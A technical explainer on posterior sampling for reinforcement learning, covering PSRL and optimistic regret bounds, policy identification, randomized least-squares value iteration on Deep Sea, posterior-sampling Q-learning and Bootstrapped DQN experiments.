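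That was too pessimistic for finite MDPs. In the same year, Azar, Osband and Munos published UCBVI, which works backwards through the episode and adds a bonus to each Q-value. It never plans over a set of models, so it needs only ordinary computation, and its regret grows at the best possible worst-case rate. The case for sampling over optimism in finite MDPs therefore rests mainly on measured performance. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a grid world with 100 states, a variant of PSRL did about as well as PSRL itself and had lower regret than UCBVI. The comparison covered only four runs in that one environment.

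### Closing the gap to the best possible rate

If an environment's rules stay the same throughout an episode, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than √(H · S · A · T). The 2013 bound is larger by a factor of √(S · H), which is about 11 for RiverSwim with 20-step episodes.

Osband and Van Roy removed a factor of √S from the regret bound for priors that give each state and action its own independent Dirichlet distribution. Planning reduces each row of transition probabilities to one number, the expected value of the next state. They showed that this number varies no more under a Dirichlet draw than under a matching normal distribution, however many states there are. The error after n visits is then about H/√n instead of H · √(S/n), and the regret bound becomes H · √(S · A · T).

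Osband and Van Roy (2017) conjectured that a factor of √H could also be removed from the regret bound, because the proof allows for the worst possible error at every step, even though an agent that has reached a worthless state can lose nothing more in that episode.

To test this, they used chains of up to 100 states, with episodes as long as the chain. Only the policy of going right at every step earned anything on average. According to the bounds, doubling the length should multiply the number of episodes needed for learning by 32 for UCRL2. For PSRL, the multiplier should be 16 if its proven bound is tight and 8 if the conjecture is right. PSRL's results closely matched the conjecture. A version that added normally distributed noise to the values, for which the argument about worthless states fails, matched the multiplier of 16. PSRL learned the optimal policy in every run, although these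 chains were deliberately hard and did not come from the prior.

Narrowing UCRL2's confidence sets by up to a factor of 100 sometimes helped, but it did not improve how learning time grew with the length of the chain. With very narrow sets, some runs never found the optimal policy.

In September 2026, Goo and Hong proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that the regret of unmodified PSRL has the best possible growth rate in its leading term under any prior. Their main theorem lets the rewards and transition probabilities change from step to step within an episode, so the agent has H times as much to learn and the best possible rate becomes H · √(S · A · T).

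| Work | Prior | Rules within an episode | Bound on Bayesian regret | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | any | fixed | H · S · √(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Osband and Van Roy, 2017 | independent Dirichlet rows | fixed | H · √(SAT) | √(HSAT) |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | any | may change | H · √(SAT) | H · √(SAT) |

The table omits constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. "Minimax-optimal" here means that no algorithm's regret grows more slowly on the hardest priors. This is a weaker property than being Bayes-optimal for a given prior.

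Allowing any prior matters because different parts of an environment are often related. Customers who like cameras probably also buy lenses, so a sensible prior for the shop would link the two, which independent Dirichlet priors on the transition rows cannot do.

General priors are difficult because the sampled transition probabilities P′ and the sampled values V′ come from the same draw. A draw that exaggerates the chance of reaching a state may also exaggerate that state's value. A proof can cover every possible V′ at once, but this brings back the √S factor.

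Goo and Hong avoid most of this cost by comparing both models with the observed frequencies, p̂. Writing V for the optimal values in the true model, they split the transition part of the Bellman error into three terms:

Σ (P′ − P) · V′ = Σ (P′ − p̂) · V′ + Σ (p̂ − P) · V + Σ (p̂ − P) · (V′ − V)

The term with P and V concerns only the true model. For a fixed model, V is a fixed list of numbers, so the term is the error of an ordinary average and does not grow with S. The term with P′ and V′ is the same quantity for the sampled model. Goo and Hong define a confidence set of MDPs for which this error is small on the data. The true model is almost always in this set, so the sampled model is too, by the same symmetry as before.

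Only the mismatch term, with V′ − V, needs protection against every possible list of values. It is a product of two errors, and both shrink as the agent learns. Goo and Hong use the Bellman equation to show that the variation of V′ − V over an episode is small whenever the model errors and the regret are small. In simplified form, with x for the total regret, this leads to an inequality of the form

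x ≤ a + √(b · x), which implies x ≤ 2a + b

where a is of order H · √(S · A · T) and b is of order S² · A · H², up to logarithms. The extra dependence on the number of states therefore ends up in b, which barely grows with time.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this lower-order term is larger than the leading term until the agent has completed S³ · A · H episodes. That is 8,640 episodes for RiverSwim with 20-step episodes, and about 1.8 billion for Strens's Maze, which has 264 states, four actions and 24 steps per episode. Goo and Hong's result is about the long run, and the optimal rate for a small number of episodes remains unproved.

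The theorem also assumes that the agent draws exactly from the posterior and finds the exact optimal policy for each draw. Planning in a finite MDP is routine, but exact sampling can be very hard under a prior that links many parts of the environment, so the theorem covers many priors that an agent could use only approximately. Goo and Hong leave approximate sampling and planning to future work.

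Hao and Lattimore claimed a regret rate in 2022, but Moradipari and colleagues found an error in its proof in 2023 and supplied a corrected construction. Moradipari and colleagues leave the 2022 rate out of their list of earlier results. Their bound requires additional assumptions about the prior and includes a possibly large constant for an initial learning period.

Bounds that grow with S are useless when there are infinitely many states. Goo and Hong therefore also analyze linear-mixture MDPs, whose transition probabilities combine known functions using d unknown weights at each step. When the rewards are known, regret grows in proportion to d instead of √(S · A). *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves that regret grows more slowly than time even when the state space is unbounded. Its agent represents its beliefs about the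 dynamics with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions.

### Guarantees for every environment

Worst-case bounds do not average over the prior, so the difference between the sampled and true optimal values does not cancel. To prove these bounds, researchers have changed the algorithm, usually to make the agent's estimate at least as high as the true optimal value with high probability.

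Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, did this for tasks without episodes. For each well-explored state-action pair, their agent draws roughly S samples from a posterior widened by dividing all the counts by a constant. When planning, it chooses both an action and which sample to use for that action. For pairs with few visits, it uses a separate, optimistic sampling rule.

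They first announced a regret bound of D · √(S · A · T), where D is the diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest route. This would have improved on UCRL2's bound by a factor of √S, but the proof relied on a lemma that bounded the error of observed frequencies independently of the number of states, even for the worst-case values. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) showed that the lemma is false.

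Suppose the agent observes 100 transitions and there are a million equally likely next states. The observed frequencies give all the probability to at most 100 states, whose combined true probability is at most 1 in 10,000. If those states have high values and all others have a value of zero, the estimate is wrong by almost the full range of values. According to the lemma, the error should be below a quarter of that range with 95 percent probability. *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (2020) examined the same lemma and found that this kind of error grows with √S. In the journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2023), the bound is D · S · √(A · T), the same as UCRL2's.

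OPSRL, an algorithm by Tiapkin and colleagues, achieves the best possible worst-case regret rate for episodic tasks, up to logarithmic factors. It also widens the posterior and, for each state and action, uses the most favourable of several draws. Its prior assumes that every untried action leads to an imaginary state that gives a reward of 2 per step, more than any real reward. Each draw then has at least about an 8 percent chance of matching or exceeding the true expected value of the next state, so with enough draws, at least one almost certainly does.

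The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For 100 states, four actions, 50 steps and 10,000 episodes, the theorem requires about 276 draws per state and action at each step for its guarantee to hold with 95 percent confidence. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) extended optimistic posterior sampling to stochastic shortest path problems, in which the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost. The rate is again optimal.

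The extra draws seem to matter more for the proofs than for performance. When Osband and Van Roy let the agent use the best of several draws, it performed almost exactly like PSRL but took more computation. Tiapkin and colleagues considered it an open question whether PSRL with a single, unwidened draw has a comparable worst-case guarantee. Goo and Hong's theorem does not settle the question because it concerns regret averaged over the prior.

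### Finding the best policy instead of earning reward

Sometimes the reward collected during learning does not matter. A shop might run a trial only to choose the policy it will use afterwards. It wants to find the best policy in as few episodes as possible, with a probability of error of at most some small δ. This problem is called best-policy identification.

An agent that keeps its regret low can be slow to learn what to do in states that the best first action rarely leads to. If inferior actions lead straight to those states, the agent should deliberately take them in order to learn, but an agent that minimizes regret soon stops doing so.

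Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, adapted posterior sampling to this problem. Their algorithm, PIPS, repeats these steps:

1. Find the best policy for the model that fits the data so far.
2. Draw MDPs from a widened posterior until one turns up in which that policy is not optimal. This MDP is the challenger.
3. Give each state and action an artificial reward for how strongly the fitted model and the challenger disagree about it.
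4. Adjust the exploration policy to collect more of this artificial reward, and use it for the next episode. Occasionally, steer towards a randomly chosen state and action instead.

Unlike PSRL, PIPS uses its sampled model only to decide which data to collect. When many draws in a row produce no challenger, the agent stops and recommends its current policy.

Kone and Jamieson proved that, as δ approaches zero, the expected number of episodes is log(1/δ)/Γ. Here Γ measures how quickly the best exploration policy can distinguish the true environment from every alternative with a different optimal policy. No algorithm with the same error guarantee can do better in this limit. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles log(1/δ), which roughly doubles the number of episodes once δ is small enough.

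In experiments, PIPS had its largest advantage over PSRL and an optimistic method in an environment where useful exploration requires taking inferior actions. The experiments also included an eight-state RiverSwim and a "combination lock", where one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards and a single optimal policy. It gives no explicit limit on the number of episodes at moderate confidence levels, and its extension to finding a near-optimal policy does not yet have an optimal guarantee.

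## Sampling value functions instead of models

Before every episode, PSRL draws a complete MDP and solves it. For RiverSwim, it draws only 12 rows of transition probabilities. A robot with a camera faces more possible images than anyone could list, so it cannot draw or solve such a model. Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2022) note in *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this limits model-based sampling to small problems and rules out many in which the agent observes images or text.

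However, the agent needs only Q-values to act, and a Q-function can be much smaller than a model. An online shop with 100,000 products could predict the value of suggesting each one from a few dozen features, such as price and category. Learning about one camera then also changes the agent's estimates for similar cameras. The agent can represent its uncertainty as a distribution over the feature weights, draw one set of weights before each episode, and act greedily on the resulting Q-values. Q-value sampling, which Dearden and colleagues introduced in 1998, used neither shared weights nor a single draw per episode.

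### Deep exploration and Deep Sea

An agent that explores deeply also values an action for what it could learn later from the states the action leads to. The shop agent must explore this way to discover the lens.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a problem called Deep Sea. The agent is a diver who starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid. At every step the diver sinks one row and moves left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. The diver can open a chest in the bottom right corner only by going right at every step. The chest holds treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability. Each step right along this route gives a reward of −0.01/N, for a total of −0.01. The best policy therefore earns 0.99 if there is treasure. If there is a bomb, the best policy is to go left and earn 0. The diver has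 two actions and must learn in each cell which one moves right.

A greedy agent never sets out for the chest, because the contents are worth 0 on average and the trip carries a penalty of 0.01. A bonus for actions that reveal something immediately does not help either, because once the agent knows what the buttons in the first cell do, moving right from that cell incurs a penalty and reveals nothing new at that step.

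A dithering agent opens the chest only if all N of its choices happen to be right. Even if it acts completely at random, the probability is (1/2)^N per episode, so it needs about 2^N episodes on average. For N = 50 that is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ episodes, or 36 years at a million episodes per second. (The paper at one point puts the number at over a quintillion, which is about a thousand times too high.)

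An optimistic agent assumes the chest contains treasure until it opens it. In each cell, the agent presses the button that moves it right if it knows which one that is, and guesses otherwise. A wrong guess makes the episode fail but reveals the correct button, so each of the N cells on the route can cause at most one failure. The agent therefore opens the chest after at most N failed episodes, and after N/2 on average.

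A sampling agent draws "treasure" or "bomb" with equal probability before each episode. If it draws treasure, it behaves like the optimistic agent; otherwise, it avoids the chest. It therefore needs about twice as many episodes as the optimistic agent, or at most about 2N in expectation (100 for N = 50).

Osband and colleagues prefer sampling to optimism because sampling leads to practical algorithms for large problems, where optimism is hard to compute. Deep Sea itself gives no reason for this preference.

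Dithering fails even when going right carries no penalty. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) describes a chain of N states in which every reward is zero except at the far end. Until the agent first reaches that end, it has seen only zeros, so all its estimates are zero and it chooses between left and right at random. It needs at least 2^(N−1) − 1 episodes on average to get there. Better features don't help, because any set of features fitted to zeros predicts zero.

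### Least-squares value iteration, with and without noise

Least-squares value iteration (LSVI) is a standard way to fit a Q-function to stored experience. In the linear version, the Q-value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The agent stores every transition, meaning the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then works backwards from the last step of the episode:

1. For each stored transition, compute a target, which is the reward plus the highest estimated Q-value in the next state. At the last step, the target is just the reward.
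2. Choose the weights that minimize the squared differences between predictions and targets, plus a penalty for departing from a prior guess.
3. Use these weights to compute the targets for the step before.

LSVI's computation depends on the number of weights and stored transitions, not the number of states. However, LSVI produces a single best guess of the value function, and an agent that acts greedily on it never opens the chest in Deep Sea.

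Osband, Van Roy and Wen proposed randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) in the 2014 paper. Before each episode, the agent adds fresh normally distributed noise to every stored reward and replaces the prior guess with a new random draw from the prior. It then runs LSVI on the altered data and acts greedily on the result for that episode.

### Why a noisy fit is a posterior sample

The simplest case has one unknown number θ. Suppose its prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation equals θ plus normal noise with variance 1. The agent has three observations, which average 0.5 and so sum to 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is normal with mean 1.5/4 = 0.375 and variance 1/4 = 0.25.

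RLSVI never computes this posterior. It draws three noise terms w₁, w₂ and w₃ and a prior value θ̃, all with mean 0 and variance 1, and finds the θ that minimizes

(θ − y₁ − w₁)² + (θ − y₂ − w₂)² + (θ − y₃ − w₃)² + (θ − θ̃)²

The solution is the average of the four values that θ has to fit:

θ = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + θ̃) / 4

The solution has mean 1.5/4 = 0.375. The four random terms each have variance 1, so its variance is 4/16 = 0.25. The solution is also normally distributed, so it is an exact draw from the posterior.

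The random prior value is essential. Without it, the variance would be only 3/16, and it would be zero for an action the agent has never tried. The estimate for an untried action would then be the same in every episode, even though the agent knows least about such actions.

The identity also holds for many weights. Let X be the matrix of features, y the observed targets and z the added noise, with variance v. Let θ̃ now be a vector of prior draws with variance λ. The fitted weights are

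θ = Σ · (Xᵀ(y + z)/v + θ̃/λ), where Σ = (XᵀX/v + I/λ)⁻¹

The posterior covariance in Bayesian linear regression is Σ. The random part of the fit has covariance Σ · (XᵀX/v + I/λ) · Σ, which simplifies to Σ, and the fit's mean equals the posterior mean. An agent could therefore compute the posterior and draw from it directly, as the 2014 algorithm does. But adding noise to the data also works with fitting methods that have no formula for Σ.

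The identity covers ordinary regression, but the targets in value learning contain a maximum over actions and other estimates, which are themselves random. Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, points out the deeper difficulty that Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis, which a Q-function does not supply. For example, if suggesting a camera is worth 4, half of all customers may take it and bring in 8 each, or all of them may take it and bring in 4 each. The posterior over Q-functions is therefore not well defined without a model, so RLSVI only imitates posterior sampling.

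### How noise reaches earlier decisions

The online shop example shows how RLSVI explores deeply. Suppose the agent has learned everything about the shop from many customers except the value of the lens, which it has never suggested. Its prior for that value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

The noise on the well-known quantities averages out, but the estimate L for the lens is a fresh draw from the prior in each episode. In the next step of the backward calculation, the cart is worth the larger of L and the 3 it earns at the checkout. Half of all customers take the camera, so suggesting it is worth half the cart's value. This exceeds the notebook's 2 whenever L is above 4, which happens in about 21 percent of draws. In those episodes, the agent suggests the camera and, if the customer takes it, then suggests the lens. On average, it first tries the lens after nine or ten customers.

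The uncertainty about the lens thus makes the value of recommending the camera one step earlier uncertain, even though the agent knows exactly how customers respond to the camera. In longer problems, the uncertainty spreads back through more steps and is weaker where the agent is less likely to reach the uncertain action.

Osband and colleagues warn that an agent that uses the same transition in several steps of the backward calculation must add the same noise to it each time. With new noise at each step, the transition would look good in some steps and bad in others. These errors would partly cancel, so the agent would less often be optimistic enough to set out to explore.

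In the tabular case, where every state-action pair has its own weight, RLSVI amounts to adding noise to the average rewards and solving the model that best fits the data. It therefore uses a model here, and avoids one only when states share features. The noise for a state-action pair has variance β/(n + 1) after n visits, where β sets the overall amount. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares this noise with the bonus in UCBVI, which shrinks at a similar rate but is always positive.

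### Experiments on Deep Sea

Osband and colleagues first tested the tabular version of RLSVI on grids with N = 10. It had more regret than PSRL but less than the optimistic UCRL2. They then measured how many episodes each method needed to bring its average regret per episode below 0.5. According to the regret bounds, doubling N should multiply the number of episodes by 32 for RLSVI and by 128 for UCRL2, and the results largely matched these predictions.

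PSRL and UCRL2 cannot generalize through a Q-function with shared features, so the next tests used RLSVI alone. With N = 50 and 50 random features per row of the grid, its regret per episode soon fell towards zero. RLSVI's learning time grew roughly with the square of N. The conditions were favourable because Osband and colleagues had built the features so that some combination of them matched the optimal Q-function exactly. When they distorted the features, RLSVI still worked with moderate errors but failed when the errors were large and the features few.

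The amount of noise also mattered. In the original Deep Sea, where rewards are deterministic, small amounts worked best. When Osband and colleagues added random variation to the rewards, agents with too little noise sometimes settled on a poor policy after unlucky observations and never opened the chest, while too much noise only slowed learning. Too little prior variance could also prevent learning, but even a very large prior variance did no harm.

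They also tried the statistical bootstrap, which needs no noise setting. Before each episode, the agent resamples its stored transitions with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The bootstrap did about as well as the best noise level in each version of the problem. In a new environment, an experimenter would not know that level in advance.

### Regret bounds for noisy values

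The 2014 paper proved that the Bayesian regret of tabular RLSVI is at most of order

√(H³ · S · A · T), up to logarithmic factors

for environments drawn from a certain Dirichlet prior, where H is again the number of steps in an episode. Since the transition probabilities may change within an episode, the best possible worst-case rate is H · √(S · A · T), and the bound exceeds it by a factor of √H.

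The proof for PSRL relied on the sampled and true models having the same distribution, which is not true of RLSVI's draws. Osband and colleagues instead show that RLSVI's values are high enough on average. They call a random quantity X stochastically optimistic relative to Y if

E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every increasing convex function u

In other words, every gambler who likes risk would prefer X. If X and Y are normally distributed, this means the mean and variance of X are each at least as large as those of Y.

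With enough noise, RLSVI's value estimate at the last step of an episode is stochastically optimistic relative to the true value. Taking averages and maxima preserves this relation, so it carries back to the first step. RLSVI's estimate there is therefore at least as high, on average, as the optimal value. This means the agent's regret is at most, on average, the difference between the estimated value and the value the agent obtains. That difference shrinks as the agent collects data.

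The proof needs much more noise than the experiments used. It sets the variance to 3H². For 20-step episodes, this gives a standard deviation of about 35, although no episode can return more than 20. The proof also starts every estimate at H, the highest possible value. In the tabular Deep Sea tests, the variance was 75 times smaller relative to H², and the estimates started at zero.

To cover hard problems that are rare under the Dirichlet prior, Russo proved a worst-case bound of order

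H^(5/2) · S^(3/2) · √(A · T)

The main step of the proof was to show that each sampled value function has a substantial chance of being at least as high as the true optimum. This happens whenever the total noise along the optimal policy's route outweighs the estimation errors, even if the noise is unfavourable at some steps. To make this likely enough, the proof again uses a lot of noise. For six states, two actions and 20-step episodes, the noise on an untried action has a standard deviation of about 385, while rewards lie between 0 and 1.

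Russo conjectured that careful analysis could remove the extra factor of S. *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2020) reduced this factor to √S with a variant that clips the value estimates. *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2021) achieved the best possible rate when T is large. Adding noise can therefore match optimism even in the worst case, although not with RLSVI in its original form.

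These bounds apply to tabular MDPs. *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2019) gave a worst-case regret bound for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Its agent uses the fitted Q-value where it has enough data, the highest total reward still possible in the episode where it has little, and a blend of the two in between.

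### Posteriors over any class of Q-functions

Dann and colleagues went beyond linear features. Their agent starts with any set of candidate Q-functions and a prior over them. To define a posterior without a model, they replace the missing probability of the data with a score based on the squared temporal-difference error, the difference between a Q-value and its target:

(Q(s, a) − r − V(s′))²

A candidate with smaller errors gets a higher score, but on its own this score favours candidates that predict a less variable future. Suppose one candidate values the cart with a camera at 8 and suggesting the camera at 4. Half of all customers take the camera, so the target is 8 or 0 and the squared error is always 16. A second candidate values the cart at 3 and the suggestion at 1.5, so its target is 3 or 0 and its squared error is always 2.25. The second candidate gets a much higher score, even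 though both satisfy the Bellman equation for the camera exactly.

Dann and colleagues correct this by dividing each score by the average score of other possible Q-values with the same V. Even the best estimate for the camera has an average squared error of 16 if the cart is worth 8, and 2.25 if the cart is worth 3. With enough data, the division cancels this unavoidable error, so the two candidates tie on the camera data. The choice between them then depends on data about what happens after the camera is in the cart.

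The prior also gives extra weight to candidates with a high value in the starting state. Before each episode, the agent draws a complete Q-function from the posterior and acts greedily on it. Dann and colleagues proved a worst-case regret bound over K episodes of order

b · √(C · D · K)

Here b limits the size of the Q-values. C measures the size of the candidate set. For a finite set with a uniform prior, C is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates, or about 14 for a million candidates. D measures how wrong a candidate that fits the earlier data well can still be about the states it leads to next. In linear MDPs, the resulting regret guarantee is proportional to d, whereas earlier guarantees for posterior sampling grew with d².

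The candidate set must contain the optimal Q-function. It must also contain, at least approximately, the function that the Bellman equation gives for the previous step when applied to any candidate at the current step. The second condition is demanding because adding candidates can break it.

Computation is a greater obstacle, because Dann and colleagues knew of no provably efficient way to draw from their posterior. The normalizing average depends on the candidate value function for the next step, so the agent has to draw the value functions for all steps jointly. They left open whether approximate draws would work in practice and which function classes would permit efficient sampling.

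### Q-learning with posterior samples

RLSVI is tractable, but it refits its Q-function to all the stored data before each episode, so each fit takes longer than the last. Q-learning avoids this by making one small correction to its Q-function after each step. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) combines Q-learning with Thompson's rule in an algorithm called PSQL.

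For every state, action and step of the episode, the agent stores an estimate Q̂ and a visit count n. These define a normal distribution with mean Q̂ and a variance proportional to 1/(n + 1). At each step, the agent draws a value for every available action and takes the action with the highest draw. It then computes a target z from the reward and the next state and updates the estimate:

Q̂ ← (1 − α) · Q̂ + α · z, with α = (H + 1)/(H + n)

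With α = 1/n, Q̂ would be the plain average of all targets, which is what Bayes' rule gives if the targets are unbiased. But early targets are unreliable because they rely on poor estimates of the next state's value. The larger α gives recent targets more weight. In a 20-step episode, the hundredth target counts for 17.5 percent of the new estimate instead of 1 percent. Earlier work chose this rate to make a proof work. Agrawal and colleagues derive it from a modified form of Bayes' rule that adds uncertainty while n is small.

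PSQL makes new draws at every step, which seems to give up deep exploration and also makes optimism hard to maintain. An optimistic value at one step requires an optimistic value at the next, so if each draw has a 16 percent chance of being optimistic, the chance over 20 steps falls to 0.16²⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁶. The usual remedy is to take the highest of several draws, but Agrawal and colleagues estimate that in Q-learning this would make the errors grow exponentially, by about a thousandfold over 20 steps with only two draws.

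The solution is to use single draws to choose actions and many draws to compute targets. To compute a target, the agent finds the action with the highest stored estimate in the next state, draws repeatedly from that action's distribution alone, and uses the highest draw. With six states, two actions, 20-step episodes and 10,000 steps, the theorem requires about 100 draws for 95 percent confidence. The targets are then almost always optimistic, and the agent stores that optimism in its estimates for earlier states, so it can keep heading for a distant goal even though it redraws at every step.

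Agrawal and colleagues proved that PSQL's worst-case regret is at most of order H² · √(S · A · T), a factor of H above the best possible rate. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) obtained the same rate by randomizing the learning rate α instead of the Q-values. It also showed that regret grows only as a power of log T if the best action in every state is better than the others by a fixed margin.

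| Source | Method | Type of bound | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2014 | RLSVI | Bayesian | H^(3/2) · √(SAT) |
| Russo, 2019 | RLSVI | worst case | H^(5/2) · S^(3/2) · √(AT) |
| *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* | RLSVI with clipping | worst case | H² · S · √(AT) |
| *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes* | randomized values | worst case | H · √(SAT) |
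| Agrawal and colleagues, 2025 | PSQL | worst case | H² · √(SAT) |
| *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* | random learning rates | worst case | H² · √(SAT) |

All the bounds in the table omit constants, logarithms and lower-order terms, and T counts steps.

In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, a simpler version of PSQL that uses a single draw for the target did better than the version with a proven regret bound. The simpler version still has no such bound. PSQL takes little computation, but it needs a separate estimate for every state and action, so it does not solve the problem of large environments.

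For those, the methods with guarantees either assume linear features or require draws that nobody knows how to compute efficiently. Neural networks are more flexible than linear features, but training one from scratch on newly perturbed data before every episode would take far too long. A faster approximation is to train a fixed number of estimates in parallel, each on its own perturbed copy of the data, and pick one at random for each episode. Bootstrapped DQN applies this idea to deep networks.

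## Bootstrapped DQN: an ensemble of value estimates in one network

In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband, Blundell and colleagues trained about ten Q-functions in parallel within one neural network to avoid refitting one before every episode.

### The bootstrap and DQN

The statistical bootstrap recomputes an estimate on many resampled data sets, each as large as the original, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. It did well on Deep Sea.

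When the shop agent has seen two out of ten customers accept the camera, the camera comes out ahead of the notebook in about 32 percent of bootstrap resamples, compared with 46 percent of PSRL's draws. The bootstrap figure is lower because there is no prior to pull the estimate towards one half. If the agent has never tried an action, there is no data to resample, so the bootstrap alone provides no uncertainty about that action.

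A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a Q-value for every action. In the version for Atari video games, the state is the last four screen images. The agent keeps its latest million transitions in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches from it, which prevents successive updates from all coming from the same moment of play. It computes the targets with a target network, a copy of the weights that it refreshes only every 10,000 steps. Without this copy, every update would also shift the targets. For a transition to state s′ with reward r, the target is

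y = r + γ · Q⁻(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor, Q⁻ is the target network, and a′ is the action with the highest value in s′ according to the current network. Using one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it reduces overestimation. This variant has the name Double DQN, and Osband and colleagues used it throughout. An ordinary DQN agent explores by epsilon-greedy dithering.

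### One network with many heads

Bootstrapped DQN gives the network K separate outputs, or heads, each with its own Q-value for every action. In the Atari version, the heads share the convolutional layers, which process the images, and each head adds two layers of its own. The agent works as follows:

1. Before each episode, pick one head at random.
2. In every state, take the action with the highest Q-value according to that head, until the episode ends.
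3. Store each transition in a common replay buffer, along with a mask of K numbers that determines which heads train on it.
4. Draw a batch from the buffer. For each head, compute the targets with that head's own target network and multiply its update by its number in the mask.
5. Divide the updates to the shared layers by K, since ten heads would otherwise change these layers much faster than one.

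The mask resamples the data as they arrive. In a bootstrap sample from a large data set, the number of copies of any one observation roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the agent can draw that number for each head as soon as it observes a transition. About 37 percent of the draws are zero, and the head never trains on those transitions. Osband and colleagues used a simpler mask in their experiments, which gives each head the data from an episode with probability p. If p = 1, every head trains on all the data, and the method becomes a plain ensemble.

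With K = 10 heads and p = 1, Bootstrapped DQN took less than 20 percent longer to train than DQN on the same machine.

### Why each head has its own targets

Suppose five heads give the same estimates for everything in the shop except the lens, which the agent has never suggested. Four heads value it at 1 and the fifth at 9. Under the fifth head's estimates, a cart with a camera is worth 9, so suggesting the camera is worth 4.5, more than the notebook's 2. Under the other four heads' estimates, the cart is worth the 3 it earns at the checkout, so suggesting the camera is worth only 1.5. The agent therefore sets out to try the lens in one episode out of five.

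If the heads instead computed their targets from the average of their Q-values, the lens would be valued at 2.6, less than going to the checkout. All five heads would then learn to value the camera at 1.5, and the agent would never suggest it. The heads would still disagree about the lens, but their disagreement would not affect the decision one step earlier. Separate target networks let each head learn from its own estimates, so uncertainty about a distant reward also affects the first action.

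No head needs to start with the right policy for the whole task. Consider a chain of 50 states where the reward is at the right end. If a head's initial preferences were coin tosses, it would prefer going right in every state with probability 1/2⁵⁰. But the agent can advance in stages. Suppose it has reached the tenth state and has never gone right from there. It needs just one head that values going right in that state highly enough. If each of ten heads had an independent, even chance of this, at least one would do so with probability 1023/1024. (Real heads share data and often layers, so they are not independent and the probability is lower.)

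Training then carries the high value back from the tenth state to the first, one target at a time. When the agent next picks that head, it goes to the tenth state and tries the new action. The result corrects the estimate, and the same process can begin one state further on.

### The chain experiments

Osband and colleagues tested bootstrapped DQN on chains of N states, with episodes of N + 9 steps that start near the left end. The agent can earn a small reward on the left or 10 per episode by going all the way right. They counted a chain as learned once the agent had earned 10 in a hundred episodes. An agent without deep exploration needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average to reach that point. For 22 states, that is 2,147 episodes, more than the 2,000 in each run.

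"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" compared bootstrapped DQN with three other agents that used the same network architecture. One followed a single Q-function with epsilon-greedy exploration, one picked a new head at every step, and one took the action that most heads preferred. Only bootstrapped DQN, which kept one head for the whole episode, learned the long chains.

The voting agent trained its heads the same way, so its failure came from how it chose actions. In the shop, the four heads that rate the notebook higher would outvote the fifth every time. An agent that picks a new head at every step would have to draw the fifth head twice in a row to try the lens, which happens in one attempt out of 25 instead of one in five.

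The agent still explored deeply with only a few heads, and even when all heads trained on the same data, although more heads made learning more reliable. Learning was less reliable when the input was a list with a single 1 marking the agent's position, and two out of ten runs failed to learn the optimal policy within 2,000 episodes.

In another chain, where going right succeeded only half the time, bootstrapped DQN had about as little regret as PSRL over 2,000 episodes, and far less than UCRL2. This is a strong result because PSRL and UCRL2 received the true list of states, while bootstrapped DQN had to learn from features.

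### Atari in 2016

Osband and colleagues then trained an agent with ten heads on 49 Atari games, for 200 million frames each. These games favour Bootstrapped DQN less than the chains do, since in many of them small rewards guide the agent towards larger ones and dithering works well. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30 percent sooner than DQN on average, but its best scores were no better overall. They were higher than those of Osband and colleagues' own Double DQN in 24 games, lower in 24 and equal in Pong.

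"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" also measured early learning with a score based on the reward collected over the first 20 million frames. It compared this with results on 14 games, published by Stadie, Levine and Abbeel in 2015, for DQN and for an agent with an exploration bonus.

| Agent | Average early-learning score |
|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 results | 0.29 |
| Exploration bonus, 2015 results | 0.37 |
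| DQN, Osband and colleagues | 0.35 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.41 |
| Bootstrapped DQN, shared updates not divided by K | 0.62 |

The paper's main text compares 0.62 with 0.29, but these figures come from different teams' implementations. Osband and colleagues' own DQN scored 0.35, and the standard agent scored 0.41. The version that scored 0.62 also changed its shared layers faster, so some of its advantage may come from a higher effective learning rate rather than exploration. That version sometimes settled early on a worse final policy.

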